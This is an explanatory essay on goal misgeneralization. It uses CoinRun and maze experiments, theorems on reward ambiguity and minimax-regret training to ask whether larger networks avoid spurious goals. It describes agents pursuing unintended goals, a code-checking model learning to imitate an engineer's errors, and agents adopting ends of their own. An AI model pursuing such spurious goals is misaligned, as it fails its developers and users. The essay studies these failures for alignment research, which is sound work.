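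Agents also learn capabilities more easily than goals during training. Avoiding lava is useful whether the agent is after the coin or the end of the level, so every level with lava helps it learn that skill, but only levels that separate the coin from the end help it learn which goal to pursue. Langosco and colleagues add that a more capable agent may be more dangerous, since it can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable agent only causes accidents.

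The distinction between bias and variance also applies to language models. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how misalignment changes with a model's intelligence and the complexity of its task. It splits the errors of frontier reasoning models into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is not. A spurious goal would appear as bias, so a larger model could make fewer errors overall by reducing variance while its bias stayed the same.

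### Equal reward on every training case

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin lies against the wall at the right-hand end, and reaching it ends the level. Imagine a second developer who doesn't care about coins and wants an agent that runs to the end. This developer would use the same levels and pay the same reward at the same moment. Let $R$ be the reward for the coin, $\tilde R$ the reward for the end, and $\pi_\theta$ the behavior of a network with parameters $\theta$. If $R(\tau) = \tilde R(\tau)$ for every trajectory that is possible in training, then

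$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[\tilde R(\tau)].$$

Training uses the gradient to adjust the parameters, and the equation holds whether $\theta$ has a thousand entries or a trillion. If the two developers start from the same parameters and random seed, they will get identical agents. Once the coin moves, that agent will not do what at least one of them wanted. A goal is spurious only relative to what a developer wanted, and if nothing in training depends on what the developer wanted, a large network has no more information about it than a small one.

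Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give this situation a general definition, which they call goal-environment ambiguity. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of distributions available for training, $U$ the training objective and $\tilde U$ some other goal. The environment is ambiguous between the two if, for every distribution $\sigma$ in $\mathcal{S}$,

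$$\arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U],$$

meaning that the best policies for one goal are exactly the best policies for the other. This asks for less than equal reward on every trajectory. The two goals may penalize mistakes differently, so training could still push toward one of them along the way, but an agent that has become optimal for one goal is optimal for both.

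The paper then proves that if the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a goal that diverges substantially from it elsewhere, a training strategy may produce an agent that pursues the other goal instead of $U$ on new distributions. The result applies to strategies that could output any agent optimal on the training distributions. These agents already perform optimally in training, so greater capability on the training tasks does not avoid the problem.

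The theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is. It also assumes that the training strategy does not favor any capable agent over another, whereas real training has inductive biases, or tendencies to settle on some solutions over others. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a larger network might be biased toward the intended goal, which is the main way size could still help when the reward is ambiguous.

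The agent experiments don't suggest that developers can rely on such biases. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor goals that are easier to learn, because they involve simpler features or bring reward more often. In one experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had shown whether the color or the shape mattered. A larger network might favor shape, but that would help only if the developer wanted lines rather than yellow objects.

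A single agent can learn two spurious goals in training. Langosco's agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's predictions were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic gave its highest value to the position just in front of the wall. So, from the same levels and reward, the actor had learned "go right" and the critic had learned something like "get to the wall".

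Barak and Edelman are more optimistic. They describe a system trained in the current way as, by default, a maximizer of its training objective, and argue that a long-term goal would emerge consistently only if it were correlated with that objective. In CoinRun, a goal that nobody intended met this condition, because reaching the end was perfectly correlated with getting the coin. In the comments on their essay, Vanessa Kosoy raises a similar worry about longer-term goals, suggesting that selecting for success at a short-term task might produce an agent that treats the task as a means to some end of its own.

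Friedl and colleagues also describe a case closer to present uses of AI. Developers train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer who is always right in training. The model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These goals produce the same answers until the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer instead makes mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will imitate the engineer. This would usually be classed as a wrong reward rather than goal misgeneralization, but greater capability still reliably leads to the wrong goal, since a weaker model might miss the pattern in the mistakes.

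### How many distinguishing levels an agent needs

If agents learn the wrong goal because running to the end earns the same reward as getting the coin, then moving the coin in a few training levels should help. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of levels. They tested each agent on levels where the coin's position was always random, and counted how often it missed the coin and ran to the end. Randomizing the position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure, and randomizing it in more levels reduced it further.

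The network was the same throughout and could evidently learn to go for the coin, so a lack of parameters doesn't explain why the original agent didn't. That agent's 100,000 training levels were varied in the ordinary sense, with different layouts and obstacles. This variety made it good at running and jumping, but the coin was always at the end. Langosco and colleagues write that "diversity of a different sort is needed". They even list a varied training environment among the preconditions for goal misgeneralization, since without it the agent would not stay competent in new levels.

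Some exceptions do more than others to correct a spurious goal. In another maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that the researchers let appear anywhere within a region around the upper right corner. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising. It is likely because an agent that heads for the corner first is hardly penalized when the cheese is only a few squares away.

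Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how rare the exceptions can be before training overlooks them. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, and let the reward on each level lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the spurious goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so on average

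$$\text{loss} \le \alpha.$$

Training never finds the perfect policy, so suppose it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the agent with the spurious goal scores well enough that training could produce it.

If an agent with the spurious goal has a loss of at least $C$ on every distinguishing level, and these levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the total, its average loss is at least $\alpha C$. Training that gets closer than $\alpha C$ to the optimum therefore rules that agent out. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and the loss on each is 0.5, the average loss is 0.005. A network that trains to within 0.02 of the optimum could keep the spurious goal, while one that trains to within 0.004 could not. If larger networks get closer to the optimum, they should need fewer distinguishing levels. But when $\alpha$ is zero, the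 average loss is also zero, and even perfect training leaves the spurious goal in place.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Their ordinary method draws levels from a fixed distribution. The table also includes the CoinRun result for comparison.

| Game | Intended goal | Spurious goal | Share of distinguishing levels that helped |
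|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Reach the end of the level | 2% greatly reduced the failure |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% needed |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% enough |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% needed |

Below these shares, agents in the three maze games still did well on ordinary levels but scored highly on the spurious goal in levels that distinguish it from the intended one. A few distinguishing levels in training therefore don't guarantee that an agent will abandon the spurious goal, even when the reward on each of them is correct.

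The group's remedy is to let a second process choose the levels. It looks for high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward that the agent gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for a level and $V$ for the expected reward. If an agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is high on exactly those levels where the cheese is elsewhere. The process keeps such levels and trains the agent on them again, so a rare exception becomes a frequent one. The researchers prove that an agent trained to within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on any new mixture of the same levels.

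In the corner game, every version of this method avoided the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The most advanced version did well in all three games at every share above zero, but it used exact knowledge of the best possible reward, which is rarely available outside small mazes. The same method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. With no distinguishing levels, the method succeeded only if it could create them by editing other levels. It also requires a reward that is reliable on the exceptions, which developers may not have.

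### Network size in the coin game

The experiments by Langosco's and Abdel Sadek's groups changed the levels and kept one type of network, so they show an effect of data but don't measure the effect of size. Cobbe and colleagues, who built Procgen, the collection of generated games that Langosco's group modified, varied both the size of the network and the number of training levels, but they drew training and test levels from the same distribution. In CoinRun, which they introduced in an earlier paper, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the coin is also at the far right of every level. An agent that runs right gets the same score there as an agent that seeks coins, so any improvement from a larger network is an improvement in capability.

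OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a summary of that earlier work, mentions a variant in which several coins are scattered at random over platforms, so running to the right would not be enough. The agents overfitted strongly, doing much better on their training levels than on new ones. The experiment varied the number of levels. It too measured how well agents played and included no spurious goal for comparison.

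Researchers could test the hopeful argument directly by combining the two designs. They could train networks of several sizes on CoinRun, with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 1%, 2% and 10% of the levels, and compare how often equally skilled agents go for the coin. If larger networks did better at 0%, that would be evidence of a helpful inductive bias. If they did better only at 1% or 2%, size would be helping them learn from the exceptions in their training data.

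### The case for expecting size to help

The question is arguably artificial, because developers rarely enlarge a model without also changing its data. A larger model will usually have seen more varied data, so it may well have fewer spurious goals, whether because of its size or its data. This forecast is reasonable, at least for pretraining on text, but it is less convincing for the environments used to train agents, because people have to design them. CoinRun's generator, for example, could produce any number of levels with the coin always in the same place.

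*Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that dividing cases into those like the training set and those unlike it is too coarse, because generalization depends on how far and in what ways a case differs from the training set. This fits the coin and maze results, where the position of the reward mattered more than the number of layouts. It also means that a developer can't count on getting the right exceptions by adding more data without targeting it.

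Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer a more specific version of the optimistic reply. They suggest that more capable systems should also be better at finding or constructing levels on which an agent pursues the wrong goal, so progress in capability could supply the missing data. Size would then help by changing what the agent trains on. They present this as a reason for hope and do not test it with systems of different sizes. Their game with keys and chests also shows that a more flexible search can go wrong when its estimates of regret are biased.

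Another reply is that larger models learn more from each exception. Tu's group found some evidence of this in language models when the training data contained enough counterexamples. The calculation with $\varepsilon$ gives a reason to expect the same of agents. In the game with cheese on a dish, training for much longer made agents slightly more robust to rare exceptions, and a larger network might have a similar effect.

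Larger models might also be more likely to keep a spurious goal. In the reweighting experiments by Sagawa's group, networks with enough parameters memorized the exceptions and kept the spurious cue. This danger is probably smaller when a generator supplies new levels throughout training, as it ordinarily does in the maze games, because memorizing a level doesn't help if that level never returns. The danger would be more serious for a language model that sees the same few hundred corrected examples several times.

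The strongest reply concerns pretraining. The CoinRun agent started with no knowledge of coins or people, whereas a language model has been trained on a large amount of text about what people want and how they phrase requests. Some writers on AI alignment argue that such a model will understand its developers' goal before it becomes strongly goal-directed, so later training only has to direct it toward a goal it already represents. Larger models probably represent that goal better. This reply also uses the gap in Friedl's theorem, since training that starts from a pretrained model is more likely to produce some of the goals that fit the reward than others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work by Starace that tries to use the same idea by giving agents plain-language descriptions of their tasks.

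But a pretrained model represents many other things. In the example of the code checker, it may know a great deal about both correct code and what engineers overlook. A larger model should know more about both, but understanding the intended goal better doesn't by itself make the model pursue it. Pretraining helps only if it makes the intended goal easier for later training to select than the spurious one.

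### What language-model experiments add

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early results on whether training models on documents about good behavior has a lasting effect. The researchers added documents about either alignment or misalignment during what they call midtraining. The two kinds of document led to different behavior on tests close to their content. On chat tests, which were further from that content, models trained on either kind were similarly well aligned, and both did better than models without the extra documents. Neither kind made a detectable difference on tests with agents. In every case outside the training distribution, the amount of further reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents did.

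OpenAI calls these negative results and remains hopeful about other kinds of midtraining. The experiment tested only one way of adding to broad pretraining, so it doesn't show that broad pretraining is useless. It is evidence against assuming that the text a model was pretrained on will determine how it behaves as an agent, especially after a lot of reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show whether model size matters, because it compared different documents and different amounts of further training.

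The comparison of fine-tuned Llama models varied model size and found no consistent effect on reliance on spurious cues. However, those models were answering questions and following instructions, not pursuing goals over many steps.

### How far image classifiers can stand in for agents

Goals can be ambiguous in the same way as image labels. Labels can fit "tortoise" and "animal on land" equally well, just as CoinRun's rewards fit both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues also compare goal misgeneralization to reliance on unreliable features in supervised learning. In both settings, researchers kept the same network and changed the outcome by adding examples that fit only one of the two interpretations.

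The measurements apply less well to agents. Most of the evidence on CLIP measures average accuracy on collections of photographs or drawings, whereas the concern with agents is how they behave in the particular situations where two goals diverge. Average accuracy can rise a lot without improving behavior in those situations. It is also hard to tell whether a classifier fails because it lacks skill or because it learned the wrong target, as in the disagreement over whether CLIP's errors on unusual backgrounds came from the backgrounds or from confusing similar animals. The distinction is easier to see in a game, where researchers can watch an agent play competently but run past the coin.

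Agents also influence the data they learn from. A classifier that mislabels a tortoise in the surf still receives the correct label, so every exception in the training set corrects it somewhat. An agent that runs past an out-of-the-way coin gets no reward and no sign of what it missed, so it learns from that level only if it sometimes reaches the coin by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a related problem with keys and chests, where agents seldom earned a high reward by chance on the distinguishing levels, which made regret hard to estimate. Agents may therefore need more exceptions than classifiers do, or better ways of exploring the ones they get.

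Developers of language-model agents can state the goal in words as well as reward it. An instruction such as "collect the coin, wherever it is" could settle which goal is intended when the reward fits more than one, provided that training has taught the model to follow instructions even when they conflict with whatever else earned reward. Following instructions is itself a goal that training has to instil, and this requires examples that distinguish it from other goals that earn reward. The image experiments do not show how many such examples are needed. Even among three maze games by the same researchers, with similar networks and rewards, the necessary share of distinguishing examples differed by a factor of ten.
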